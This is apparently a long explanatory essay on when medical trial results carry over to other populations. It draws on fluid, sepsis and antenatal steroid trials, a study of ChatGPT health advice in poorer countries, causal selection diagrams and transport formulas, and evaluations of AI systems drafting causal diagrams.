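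Nobody had shown by experiment that fluid boluses worked in rich countries, although FEAST is often described as showing that they work there and fail in poor ones. Maitland and colleagues traced the official advice on children to two studies of 34 and 91 patients at a single specialist centre, all of whom had survived long enough to reach intensive care. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children*, a critical analysis, describes FEAST as the only randomised trial to have compared a bolus with none. Hospitals like those in FEAST can act on the result without knowing which explanation is right, but hospitals with intensive care can't, because no child in the trial had access to it.

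### A sepsis protocol in Zambia

Andrews and colleagues found a similar result in a Zambian trial of adults, published in 2017. All the patients had sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and low blood pressure. *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis*, a review, lists 209 participants, split about evenly between two groups. One group received usual care, and the other was treated under a protocol of early fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and blood transfusions.

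*Fluids in sepsis*, another review, reports that patients on the protocol received a median of 3.5 litres of fluid within six hours, while those in usual care received 2 litres. In the protocol group 48.1% died, compared with 33% in usual care, or roughly one extra death for every seven patients on the protocol. *The forgotten value of the clinical examination* (Shrestha, Dünser and Mer, 2017) points out that the protocol cleared lactate from the blood faster, which doctors take as a sign of recovery, but caused more breathing difficulty where ventilators were scarce.

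The shortage of ventilators is a reasonable explanation, but the patients differed too. In an earlier study, *Clinical characteristics, management, and outcomes of sepsis in Lusaka, Zambia*, 68% of patients with sepsis had HIV, so biology as well as equipment could have changed the effect. The protocol also had several parts, and comparing the whole protocol with usual care can't show which part did the harm.

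### Steroids before preterm birth

A steroid injection given to a woman who is about to give birth too early helps her baby's lungs mature. Vogel, Oladapo and colleagues (2017), in *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of imminent preterm birth*, report that steroids reduced newborn deaths by 31% (risk ratio 0.69, interval 0.59 to 0.81) in 22 trials with 7,188 participants. Those trials came from a review of 30, all in higher-level hospitals. Twenty of the 30 took place in high-income countries, nine in upper-middle-income countries and one in Tunisia.

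The Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT) tested whether the benefit could be extended to the places where most deaths of preterm babies occur. It randomised 101 areas in Argentina, Guatemala, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia, with nearly 100,000 births, to usual care or a programme that promoted steroids. The programme supplied the drug and trained health workers, including traditional birth attendants, to recognise women at risk. Few pregnancies had reliable dates, so the trial used the lightest 5% of babies as a stand-in for preterm ones.

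The programme raised steroid use among mothers of these small babies from 10% to 45%, but the babies died at about the same rate as those in the other areas (risk ratio 0.96, interval 0.87 to 1.06). Among all babies, newborn deaths rose by 12% (interval 2% to 22%) and stillbirths by 11%. *The Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT)’s explanations for neonatal mortality* (Althabe, Thorsten and colleagues, 2016) reports 27.4 newborn deaths per 1,000 live births with the programme and 23.9 without. The commentary *Antenatal Corticosteroids* puts the excess at more than 150 deaths, mostly of bigger babies who were probably born at or near full term.

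WHO responded in 2015 by recommending steroids only where five conditions hold:

- staff can date the pregnancy accurately
- preterm birth is imminent
- the mother has no sign of infection
- she can get adequate care during childbirth
- the baby can get adequate care afterwards, including resuscitation, warmth, help with feeding, treatment for infection and safe oxygen.

It then sponsored a trial, ACTION-I, in hospitals that could reasonably meet them. *Antenatal dexamethasone for early preterm birth in low-resource countries* (2020) reports the results for 2,852 women at 29 hospitals in Bangladesh, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The investigators supplied every hospital with ultrasound machines, oxygen monitors and devices that help newborns breathe. They enrolled women who were 26 to 34 weeks pregnant and likely to give birth within 48 hours, and gave them either the steroid dexamethasone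 or a placebo.

Of the babies born alive, 19.6% died within 28 days in the steroid group and 23.5% in the placebo group (risk ratio 0.84, interval 0.72 to 0.97), which is one death prevented for every 25 women treated. Infections in the mothers did not increase. The monitoring committee stopped the trial early because of the benefit, and stopping early for this reason tends to make an effect look somewhat larger than it is. The relative benefit was about half that in the earlier trials, but the absolute benefit was probably at least as large because so many more babies were dying.

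### What differed between the two steroid trials

| | ACT | ACTION-I |
|---|---|---|
| What the investigators randomised | Areas, to a programme or usual care | Women, to a steroid or a placebo |
| Where women received steroids | All levels of care, including the community | Hospitals that passed an assessment |
| How staff dated pregnancies | Pregnancy discs and a tape to measure the womb | Ultrasound |
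| Stage of pregnancy | Before 36 weeks | 26 weeks to just under 34 weeks |
| Treated pregnancies that ended early | 16% (baby in the lightest 5%) | 90% (birth before 37 weeks) |
| Risk ratio for newborn death, all births | 1.12 | 0.84 |

Someone who knew only that steroids had helped preterm babies in rich countries and failed in poor ones would have wrongly expected them to fail in ACTION-I. WHO's conditions would have been a better basis for predicting the result, and a hospital can check whether it meets them before it treats anyone. Kenya, India and Pakistan took part in both ACTION-I and the earlier trial in which steroids failed, so a country's income alone does not determine whether the treatment will help.

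But the two trials do not show which conditions matter. Every hospital in ACTION-I had ultrasound and better newborn care, in both arms, so the trial measured the steroid's effect when all the conditions were roughly met. To learn whether a clinic that can date pregnancies well but cannot support newborns' breathing should use steroids, investigators would have to vary those two capabilities separately.

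Most comparisons of the trials emphasise over-treatment, which means giving steroids to women who went on to have a full-term baby. The 16% and 90% in the table exaggerate the contrast, because about 11% of births worldwide are preterm and ACT counted only the lightest 5% of babies. Still, many women in ACT clearly received a drug their babies did not need. The stage of pregnancy may also matter in itself. According to *Antenatal Corticosteroid Administration in Late Preterm Singleton Pregnancies*, steroids between 34 and 37 weeks reduced breathing problems in an American trial, but a WHO trial in a lower-resource setting found no fall in deaths or severe breathing problems. The Burnet Institute's *WHO ACTION-III trial* page describes another trial at this stage, scheduled to run until 2026.

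ACT's result for small babies does not clearly contradict the earlier trials. If steroids prevented 31% of deaths among the small babies whose mothers received them, as in those trials, deaths among all small babies should have fallen by about 11%, because the programme raised use only from 10% to 45%. With ACTION-I's figure of 16%, the expected fall is about 6%. ACT's interval runs from a 13% fall to a 6% rise, so it includes both. The steroid may have worked in the preterm babies it reached, but reached too few of them for the benefit to show.

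The deaths of bigger babies are harder to explain. Althabe and colleagues suspect the steroids, which suppress the immune system, more than other parts of the programme. Care during pregnancy and birth was broadly similar in the two groups of areas, and 29% of the babies who died in the programme areas had been exposed to steroids, compared with 6% elsewhere. But the programme increased steroid use, so exposure among the dead would have risen even if steroids had done no harm. The harm was concentrated among babies above the lightest quarter, and only 11% of the babies in that group who died in the programme areas had been exposed. In the same weight group, deaths with signs of serious infection were 36% more common in the programme areas than elsewhere. Steroids would have to account for about a quarter of those deaths to explain the rise. Unless exposure was much more common among the infected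 babies, something else must have contributed, perhaps another part of the programme or a difference between the areas.

The results also did not follow the standard of care neatly. *The Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial (ACT)* (Klein, McClure and colleagues, 2016) compared the seven sites. Deaths among the smallest babies fell by 25% in Guatemala, where care was relatively good. Deaths among all babies rose by 77% in Zambia and 47% in Kenya, where few women gave birth in hospital. These results fit the idea that steroids need good care, but those from India and Pakistan do not. Deaths rose by 36% in Nagpur, India, where 70% of women gave birth in hospital. In Pakistan, where 34% did, there was no clear rise, and deaths among the smallest babies fell by 11%. These comparisons were made after the trial, and some are based on few deaths, so they cast doubt on a simple explanation more than they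 support a new one.

### A checklist for the setting

For each item below, a person needs to know what the trial had and what the target has.

- **Delivery.** Who gave the treatment, with what training and supplies? In an Ethiopian emergency department, a sepsis protocol adapted to local conditions did not reduce deaths. The evaluators, in *Effect of a tailored sepsis treatment protocol on patient outcomes*, could not tell whether it was ineffective or whether patchy supplies and uneven training of new doctors had prevented a fair test. For advice to families, delivery includes who buys and serves the food.
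- **Diagnosis.** How did staff decide whom to treat, and can staff here do the same? A clinic without ultrasound will give steroids to many women whose pregnancies are further along than they seem. FEAST excluded children with gastroenteritis, so a nurse who withholds a bolus because of FEAST has to be able to recognise a child who is dehydrated from diarrhoea.
- **Comparator.** What did the other group receive, and is it what people here get now? Children in FEAST who had no bolus still received antibiotics, slow fluids and, if they were severely anaemic, blood. In the earlier Lusaka study, 84% of patients received a litre of fluid or less in the first six hours, half the median for usual care in the later trial. Raters using GRADE can mark evidence down for a mismatch here, as they can for poor adherence.
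- **Follow-up care.** What did patients need after the treatment, including care for its side effects? For a large volume of fluid this may be a ventilator, and for a preterm baby it is oxygen, warmth and help with breathing.
- **Adherence.** How much of the treatment did people receive? In ACTION-I only 57% of women in the steroid group had all four doses, usually because the baby came first, and the treatment still worked. The benefit seemed to grow with the time between the first dose and the birth, so a hospital that women reach late in labour should expect less.

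An AI system can often fill in the trial's side of this list from the paper's methods section, but it needs the user to supply the local side. A nurse who asks about steroids for preterm birth should therefore tell the system how her clinic dates pregnancies and what the clinic can do for a newborn who can't breathe. If the advice stays the same when she adds that the clinic has neither ultrasound nor oxygen, the system has ignored two of WHO's conditions.

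### ChatGPT's health advice in four countries

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, October 2026) is the largest study of real health conversations from poorer countries. The researchers paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health from December 2022 to February 2026. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. Conversations that scored 3 or less, which the study counted as high-risk, made up 21% of health conversations in Nigeria, 22% in both India and Brazil, and 26% in Pakistan.

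The researchers then gave the judge a profile of the user, built from what the user had said in earlier ChatGPT conversations. Among the 5,657 conversations where this was possible, the high-risk share rose from 29% to 45%. In one case, ChatGPT had recommended heavy weight training, which seemed fairly harmless until the profile showed that the user had had surgery on the small intestine. The judge's instructions allowed it to take off a point for vulnerable users, which probably accounts for some of the rise. But its separate ratings of the likelihood and severity of harm, which had no such rule, also went up.

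The study shows that ChatGPT often failed to fit its advice to the person, but it does not separately identify advice that is safe where care is good but unsafe where the user lives. One of the researchers sorted 128 high-risk conversations into 12 kinds of failure, such as unsafe doses, missing warnings and failure to refer the user to a professional. None of the 12 is about care or equipment that the user could not get. Many of the examples would be errors in any country. For example, ChatGPT advised one user with severe anaemia to change their diet and exercise, which would have delayed urgent treatment.

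The profiles could include where users lived and what they earned, and the judge had instructions to consider both. However, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella do not report how often either changed a score, and they have no comparison group from a rich country. The scoring guide may even lead the judge to overlook advice that doesn't suit the user's setting, because its example of negligible-risk advice is a recommendation to consult a professional. An answer that sent a woman to a specialist 300 kilometres away could therefore score well.

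Researchers can count such errors if they look for them. In the NHS medication study, the clinician recorded mistakes about how British healthcare works as a separate kind of failure. For the donated conversations, local doctors could judge each answer twice, first as if the user lived near a well-equipped hospital and then given the facilities the user actually has. Any answer they rated safe the first time and unsafe the second would be an error of setting.

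## Using causal diagrams to decide what can be transported

When source and target differ, people can sometimes still use borrowed advice by recalculating the result for the target. In the previous section's oxygen example, this meant reweighting two groups of patients, which is right only if each group responds the same way in both places. With a causal diagram, researchers can state such assumptions and work out which calculation, if any, follows from them.

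### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

A causal diagram has a point, called a node, for each variable and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. The simplest diagram for statins is statin → cholesterol → heart attack. A dashed line with an arrowhead at each end joins two variables that share an unmeasured cause. The arrows must not form a loop, so to show feedback, such as that between ERK and EGFR in colorectal cancer, researchers need separate nodes for each protein's earlier and later levels.

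Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. Drawing an arrow from statins straight to heart attacks means that statins may affect heart attacks in ways that don't involve cholesterol, while leaving it out means that they don't.

The diagrams also help to separate what is observed from what would happen under an intervention. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to take treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone took it, where the *do-operator*, do(x), stands for setting the treatment from outside. Dialysis patients on statins died less often in registry data, probably because doctors had prescribed the drug to healthier patients, so P(y | x) was a poor guide to P(y | do(x)). To represent do(x) in a diagram, researchers erase every arrow that points at the treatment, since a patient's health no longer influences who gets it.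 Randomisation has the same effect in a real trial.

Two variables can be associated whenever an open path connects them, whichever way its arrows point. *d-separation* is the rule for working out which paths are open:

- In a chain, A → B → C, the path is open until we know B. In the simple statin diagram, once we know a patient's cholesterol level, learning whether they take a statin tells us nothing more about their risk.
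- In a fork, A ← B → C, the path is again open until we know B. Grey hair and heart disease go together because age causes both, but among people of the same age the link disappears.
- In a collision, A → B ← C, the path is closed until we know B or something that B affects. Two coin tosses are unrelated. But if we hear that at least one came up tails, and then learn that the first was heads, we know the second was tails.

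A set of variables d-separates two others if knowing the whole set closes every path between them.

### Marking where two populations may differ

To compare two populations, Pearl and Bareinboim start with a causal diagram that fits both and add *selection nodes*, drawn as squares labelled S, to make a *selection diagram*. An S node points at a variable if the mechanism behind that variable may differ between the source and target populations. The variable may respond differently to its causes, or causes left out of the diagram may be more common in one population. Leaving a variable without an S node is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both.

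These claims justify borrowing from the source population. Someone who put an S node on every variable would be accepting that the two populations might share no mechanisms, and so could use nothing learned in the source.

Where the S nodes go also matters. If heart attacks are rarer in the target only because its people are younger, the S node belongs on age, not on heart attacks. An S node on the treatment alone doesn't prevent transport. Doctors in the target may prescribe the drug more freely, but that doesn't change what would happen if everyone took it.

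### When the populations differ in age

Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. Suppose a drug raises the chance of recovery by 2 percentage points in the young (from 50% to 52%) and by 10 in the old (from 30% to 40%). The figures in all three examples are invented. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. If only 30% of people in New York are young, the average effect there is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 points. An AI that repeated the trial's 4.4 points for New York would understate the benefit there by more than 40%.

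The general version of this calculation is a *transport formula*, an equation that recombines source and target data into the target effect:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P refers to the source and P* to the target, z is an age group, and Σ_z means summing over the age groups. Applying the formula once with the drug and once without gives recovery chances of 43.6% and 36% in the target, a difference of 7.6 percentage points.

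Demographers have reweighted figures like this for about a century. The selection diagram adds a statement of when the reweighting is correct. Here the only S node points at age. None points at recovery, which encodes the assumption that people of the same age respond to the drug in the same way in both cities. The trial must also have included enough people of each age, a condition the next section covers.

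### When the trial measured only a stand-in for age

Now suppose nobody recorded age, but both the trial and a survey of the target recorded who wears reading glasses. Glasses don't influence recovery. They are a *proxy*, a variable that merely accompanies the one that matters, which here is age. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skills as their proxy.

In the trial, every old person wore glasses and no young person did. Investigators would therefore find an effect of 10 points in the 30% who wore glasses and 2 points in the rest. In the target, 70% wear glasses. There are at least two possible reasons:

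- The target is older, and glasses go with age exactly as they did in the trial. Reweighting by glasses then gives the right answer, 7.6 points.
- The target has the same mix of ages as the trial, but glasses have become fashionable and many young people wear them. The right answer is then the trial's own 4.4 points, with no reweighting.

In the second case, reweighting would treat young people in fashionable glasses as if they were old. The effect among glasses wearers in that target is only about 5.4 points, because more than half of them are young.

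The survey figure of 70% fits both explanations, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any data on treatment, outcome and proxy that fit the second kind of diagram also fit one in which the measured variable is the real modifier. Deciding whether a result can be transported therefore requires knowing why the populations differ, which we cannot learn from the data alone.

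Real proxies are also imperfect. If 90% of old people and 10% of young people wore glasses in both places, and the target really were older, reweighting by glasses would give about 6.3 points instead of the correct 7.6. This matters for advice based on health records, which are full of proxies. A postcode may stand for income, or the number of hospital visits for frailty, and these relationships may differ in another country.

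### When the treatment changes the variable that differs

In the third example, the populations differ in something that happens after treatment. A drug lowers a marker in the blood, and people with a normal level of the marker have fewer heart attacks. The drug lowers the marker in a smaller share of patients in the target population than in the trial.

| | On the drug | Not on the drug |
|---|---|---|
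| Heart attack risk if the marker is normal | 9% | 10% |
| Heart attack risk if the marker is high | 19% | 20% |
| Share with a normal marker in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share with a normal marker in the target | 50% | 20% |
| Overall risk in the trial | 11% | 18% |
| Overall risk in the target | 14% | 18% |

The drug prevented 7 heart attacks per 100 people in the trial and would prevent 4 per 100 in the target. The formula behind the last row is

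P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

This formula differs from the age formula in its last term, where the weights are the marker levels among people in the target who take the drug and, separately, among those who don't. Using the age formula here would be a serious mistake because it would hold the marker fixed and so leave out most of what the drug does. For example, if half the target takes the drug, 35% of its people have a normal marker, and applying that one figure to users and non-users alike gives a benefit of only 1 point.

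The new formula assumes that the drug's effect on the marker is the only relevant difference between the populations. It also assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both who takes the drug and their marker level, since that would make the weights from the target's records wrong. Nor can anything unmeasured influence both the marker and heart attacks. An unmeasured influence on both drug-taking and heart attacks is allowed, because the trial already accounts for it. If the target's records are too poor to provide the weights, or nobody there takes the drug yet, a short trial measuring only the marker can provide them.

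The first assumption failed in the statin trials in dialysis patients. The formula would have wrongly predicted a clear benefit from the fall in cholesterol, because it leaves out the S node that should point to heart attacks and cardiac deaths.

A result can sometimes be transported even when there is an S node on the outcome. If the difference comes from the kind of heart disease people have before treatment, researchers can add that to the diagram as a variable and move the S node to it. The age formula then applies, with kind of heart disease in place of age, as long as the trials included enough people with each kind.

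*Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability* (Tikka and Karvanen, 2018) applies the same mathematics to trials that measured only a marker, when the marker's link to the outcome is known from observation. It treats each experiment as if it came from a separate population. Doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide after heart attacks reasoned in roughly this way, with extra heartbeats as the marker, but their diagram in effect left out a direct arrow from the drugs to death.

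### The general condition

An effect is *transportable* if we can calculate its value in the target from experiments and observations in the source and observations in the target. Every causal model that fits the selection diagram and these data must give the same value.

The usual way to find a formula is to look for an *s-admissible* set, which is a set of variables that, together with the treatment, d-separates the outcome from every S node after the arrows into the treatment are removed. Once we know these variables, also knowing a person's population doesn't help us predict how they will do on the treatment. In the first example, age is s-admissible. In the second, if fashion explains the glasses, the empty set is s-admissible and we don't need to adjust for anything. In the third, the marker is s-admissible, but because the drug changes it, we have to take the weights separately from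 people on the drug and people off it.

More complicated diagrams call for the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). The rules let a researcher drop an observation, replace an action with an observation, or drop an action. Each applies only when a particular d-separation holds in the diagram. By Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion, an effect is transportable if these rules can rewrite it so that no term contains both an S and a do. Researchers can estimate the terms without S in the source, by experiment if necessary, because those terms describe what the populations share. They can estimate the terms without do in the target, because those require only observation.

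The marker example takes three steps. Ordinary probability first splits the target effect by marker level:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

The first term on the right describes heart attacks in the target among people with a given treatment and marker level. Knowing both closes every path from the S node to heart attacks, so the first rule lets us replace P* with P and use the source's figures. The last term describes how the marker responds to the drug in the target. Since nothing unmeasured influences both the drug and the marker, the second rule lets us replace do(x) with x and use the target's records. These substitutions give the formula above.

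Researchers can do all this before collecting any data, which can save them work. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's larger examples, with two S nodes, the final formula leaves out two of the diagram's variables, so researchers would know they don't need to measure them.

### What the completeness theorem says

Someone who applies the rules and finds no formula may have missed one. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves that the do-calculus, together with ordinary probability, is *complete* for transporting causal effects. This means that if the rules cannot produce a formula from a given diagram, no formula exists without further assumptions. The paper also gives an algorithm that either returns the formula or identifies the part of the diagram that rules one out.

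The smallest case where transport is impossible has a treatment, an outcome, an unmeasured trait that influences both, and an S node on the outcome. An example with two towns shows why no formula can exist. In each town, half the people have the trait, and those people take the drug and the rest don't.

In the source town, a person does well if they have the drug or the trait, but not both. Everyone there has both or neither, so everyone does badly. When investigators give everyone the drug in an experiment, the half without the trait do well.

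In the target town, everyone already does well. This could be because people there do well whatever they take, or because the rule is reversed, so that people do well if they have both the drug and the trait or neither. Both explanations fit all the observations from the target, and neither conflicts with the experiment in the source. But if everyone in the target took the drug, all of them would do well under the first explanation and only half under the second. No amount of further data of the same kind could show which is right, but an experiment in the target could.

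The example is artificial, but the pattern is common. It occurs whenever the outcome's mechanism may differ in the target and doctors there choose whom to treat for reasons nobody records. It can also arise earlier in the chain. In the marker example, if something unmeasured influenced both who took the drug and their marker level, the target's records could not supply the weights and no formula would exist.

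The qualification "without further assumptions" matters because the theorem allows every variable to change the effect of every other in any way. People usually assume more. Those who borrow a trial's risk ratio, for instance, assume that the ratio is the same in both populations, an assumption that may give an answer where the diagram alone gives none. The choice of measure also matters. *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) warns that when modifiers act on one scale, such as ratios, and researchers report the effect on another, such as percentage points, the average effect generally depends on the mix of patients and cannot simply be carried over.

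The theorem also takes the diagram as given. A formula derived from a wrong diagram can be mathematically perfect and give the wrong answer.

### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

This is the main objection to the approach, and the evidence for it is strong. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 causal diagrams from 66 studies in four leading medical journals. For 50 of the diagrams (70%), the researchers did not say what evidence supported the arrows. They cited published evidence for only 11. In 39 cases (54%), the researchers adjusted for different variables than their diagram called for, often because they lacked the data. Deng and Du did not check whether this changed the results.

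Nearly all of those diagrams were used in observational studies to choose which variables to adjust for. Drawing a selection diagram also requires knowing which mechanisms two populations share, which Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge is harder than drawing a diagram of either one.

They reply that everyone who extrapolates relies on such knowledge, even without drawing it. A doctor who tells a New Yorker that the drug adds 4.4 points has assumed that age doesn't change the drug's effect or that New Yorkers are no older. A diagram at least lets a colleague see the assumption and dispute it. This is a good reason to draw one, but it doesn't show that people can draw it correctly. A figure of 7.6 may also inspire more confidence than "probably helps", even when both rest on the same guess.

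People who are unsure which diagram is right can work out the answer under each plausible one. In the glasses example, the two answers are 4.4 and 7.6 points, and if the drug is cheap and safe, either may be reason enough to take it. If the decision depends on which answer is right, people can compare the diagrams to see what to find out next, which here is the ages of people in the target.

Data can also expose some errors in a diagram. If the diagram implies that two variables are independent once we know a third, and the data show that they are not, the diagram is wrong. But the glasses example shows that data can't reveal every error. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that an unmeasured modifier can still make the result wrong, even after researchers have adjusted for everything they measured. The next section covers ways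 to estimate how large that error is.

When there is little published research, the people who know the setting may be the best source. *Reflection on modern methods* describes a workshop in England where patients, health professionals, researchers, NHS commissioners and industry representatives drew diagrams of how online consultations affect care. People like these probably also know about support factors, such as whether a clinic can date a pregnancy accurately.

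*Causal inference*, an article for epidemiologists, concludes that diagrams are useful but neither necessary nor sufficient, although some colleagues it describes want one for every question and others avoid them at all costs. The same conclusion seems right for borrowed advice. The earlier checks on mechanism and setting can reveal a decisive difference without a diagram. Diagrams are most useful when someone needs a numerical estimate for the target population and has data from both populations.

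### A method that works without a diagram

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, offer a way to use such data when nobody knows the diagram. Their method needs results from a trial in the source and ordinary health records from the target, with the same variables in both. It searches for a set of pre-treatment characteristics, z, for which this equation holds:

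P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

The left side describes people whom the trial assigned to a treatment, and the right side describes similar people in the target who happened to take it. The two sides could differ because the populations respond differently, or because the target's patients and doctors chose treatments for reasons related to the outcome. If the sides match, the method assumes that neither problem exists among people with the same z. It starts with even odds that a set will pass and updates those odds with the data. It gives no estimate unless the best set it finds is probable enough (more than 50% in the tests).

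The method's ability to return no answer is a strength, since the rival methods that Lelova and colleagues compare it with always return a figure. But it replaces the diagram with the assumption that the two kinds of error never cancel out, and studies of statins in dialysis patients show how they could. One observational study of these patients found a benefit about as large as the general trials did, so someone comparing the two might have concluded that the general result carried over. The randomised trials on dialysis did not clearly support that conclusion. The studies measured different outcomes, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a bias that makes a treatment look better in the target population's records can hide a real difference between populations.

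So far the researchers have tested the method only on simulated data and on a marketing experiment to which they added bias. With the added bias, the method should always have rejected the full set of characteristics. It did so in all 20 runs when the bias affected 29% of customers, even with only 50 people from the experiment. When the bias affected 15%, the method rejected the set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 people and in 10 of 20 with 1,000. It could therefore miss a small group of patients who respond differently.

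The method also returns nothing when a trial result would carry over after reweighting but the target population's records are confounded, even though someone with the right causal diagram could still use the trial. It cannot help with a treatment that nobody in the target population has received.

### What AI can contribute

Once someone has supplied a diagram, software can work out whether a result can be transported. Bareinboim and Pearl's algorithm does this, as does Tikka and Karvanen's, which is part of causaleffect, a package for the statistical language R. Language models are also getting better at causal reasoning. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave AI agents written stories about what causes what, along with tables of data, and asked questions such as which variables to adjust for. Sometimes the data could not answer the question, and the correct response was to decline.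 On pass-or-fail tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1%, while most other models passed between about 67% and 81%. Each run had only about 34 such tasks. Every story concerned a single population, so no agent had to transport a result to another.

The stories also supplied the causal structure, which people with real questions lack. AI systems do worse when they have to provide it. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models about pairs of variables from six published diagrams, and whether one directly caused the other. The models drew far too many arrows. They called 40% of indirect links direct, and when asked about a real arrow in reverse, they accepted it 36% of the time. In more than 80% of these errors, the model reported confidence of 80% or higher. For the largest diagram, with 186 variables, fewer than 2% of the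 proposed arrows were in the published version. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current systems may do better.

Other researchers have found the same tendency. In *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026), AI-drafted networks contained more of the true links than networks built from data alone, but also more false ones. *InsightFlow* (2026) compared diagrams that people and a language model drew from 46 therapy sessions. The model's diagrams were about as similar to the human ones as two people's diagrams were to each other, though the model again drew more links. Some of the differences between an AI's diagram and a published one may therefore be like those between experts' diagrams.

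For transport, some of these errors are more harmful than others. An unnecessary arrow or S node usually makes the analysis more cautious, and at worst the rules yield no formula when one exists. A missing arrow or S node, or a reversed arrow, can justify a wrong formula. If an AI drew the marker in the third example as a cause of taking the drug rather than an effect of it, someone following its diagram would use the age formula and get a benefit of 1 point instead of 4.

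Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, argue that language models should never decide whether an arrow exists or which way it points. They would let the models guide a search for diagrams but leave those decisions to statistical tests on data. This is sensible for ordinary diagrams when data is plentiful. It helps less with selection diagrams because, as Lelova and colleagues note, data cannot identify them. Somebody has to judge where the S nodes go, and an AI's suggestions can inform that judgement but not replace it.

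No published study appears to have tested how well AI systems name effect modifiers or place selection nodes, so the quality of those suggestions is unknown. The closest evidence is a small study by Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025), *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, which used GPT-4o and Claude to draft a diagram of sleep and health. The second model to review the draft listed several plausible influences, including depression, flexible working hours and income, but the data did not include them, so the researchers could not test whether they mattered.

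It helps to keep the diagram small and build it in stages. *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) reports that a single prompt has been shown to produce accurate diagrams only when they have five or fewer variables and the subject is well understood. For larger diagrams, averaging 14 variables, the paper uses a five-step process and checks the results against patients' records.

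A person can do something similar in a chat by asking the AI to list the variables between the treatment and the outcome, what affects each one, and whether that mechanism could differ in the target. Asking another model the same questions is worthwhile because Kumar and colleagues found that agreement between models was a somewhat better sign of a correct answer than a model's stated confidence, although the difference could have been due to chance. The most important replies to check are those that report no difference, since each one leaves an S node out of the diagram. For a dialysis patient considering a statin, the AI should have to give evidence that lowering cholesterol prevents as many heart attacks and cardiac deaths on dialysis as it does in other people.

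## Testing for overlap and for differences nobody measured

A transport formula gives the right answer only if two conditions hold. First, every kind of person in the target population must have had a chance of being in the source study, a condition called *overlap* or positivity. Second, people who are alike in everything the researchers measured must respond alike in both populations, which fails if an unmeasured effect modifier is more common in one of them.

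Researchers can check overlap by comparing records from the two populations. They can't check directly for unmeasured modifiers without already knowing how people in the target population respond to the treatment, which is the extrapolator's circle again. But they can calculate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to change the conclusion, and sometimes they can test part of the borrowed result against something already known about the target population.

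### Reweighting by the odds of taking part

Real populations differ in many characteristics at once, so reweighting by age alone is seldom enough. The usual method reduces all the measured characteristics to one number, the odds that a person like this is in the trial and not in the target sample. It has four steps:

1. Put the trial participants and a sample of the target population in one table, with the same characteristics recorded for everyone.
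2. For each kind of person, divide the number in the trial by the number in the target sample to get the odds.
3. Give each trial participant a weight of one divided by those odds.
4. Compare the weighted average outcomes of treated and untreated participants.

Suppose a trial has 80 young and 20 old people, while a sample from the target has 40 young and 60 old. For young people, the odds of being in the trial rather than the sample are 80 to 40, or 2, so each young participant gets a weight of 0.5. For old people, the odds are 20 to 60, or one third, so each old participant gets a weight of 3. The 80 young participants now count as 40 people and the 20 old ones as 60, as in the target. If the treatment helps 5 in 100 young people and 15 in 100 old people, its benefit is 7 percentage points in the trial and 11 in the target.

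When there are many characteristics, hardly any two people match on all of them, so researchers estimate the odds with a statistical model. They can also use a model of the outcomes to predict how each person in the target would do with and without the treatment. *Doubly robust* methods combine the two models and work if either one is correct.

Very large weights indicate poor overlap. If the trial had enrolled 98 young people and only 2 old ones, each old participant would need a weight of 30, and those two people would determine 60% of the result. Statisticians measure this problem with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 50 in the first version of this trial and between 5 and 6 in the second, though both enrolled 100 people. If the trial had enrolled no old people, reweighting could not make up for their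 absence.

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2026) recommends checking the extreme weights and the effective sample size. If an AI system reports a result it has adjusted for a new population, the user should ask it for both. When the weights are too extreme or the effective sample size is too small, researchers can cap the weights or leave poorly covered people out of the target population, but then the answer no longer applies to everyone they asked about.

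Analysts can also use a model to extend the trial's pattern to people unlike any participant. In *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) developed a method with an explicit rule for this. They applied it to a trial of depression care in 150 heart patients and estimated a larger benefit in two groups drawn from American health records than in the trial. They warn that a small trial may include few or no people of a certain kind, even if such people could have joined, and that estimates for them then depend heavily on the model.

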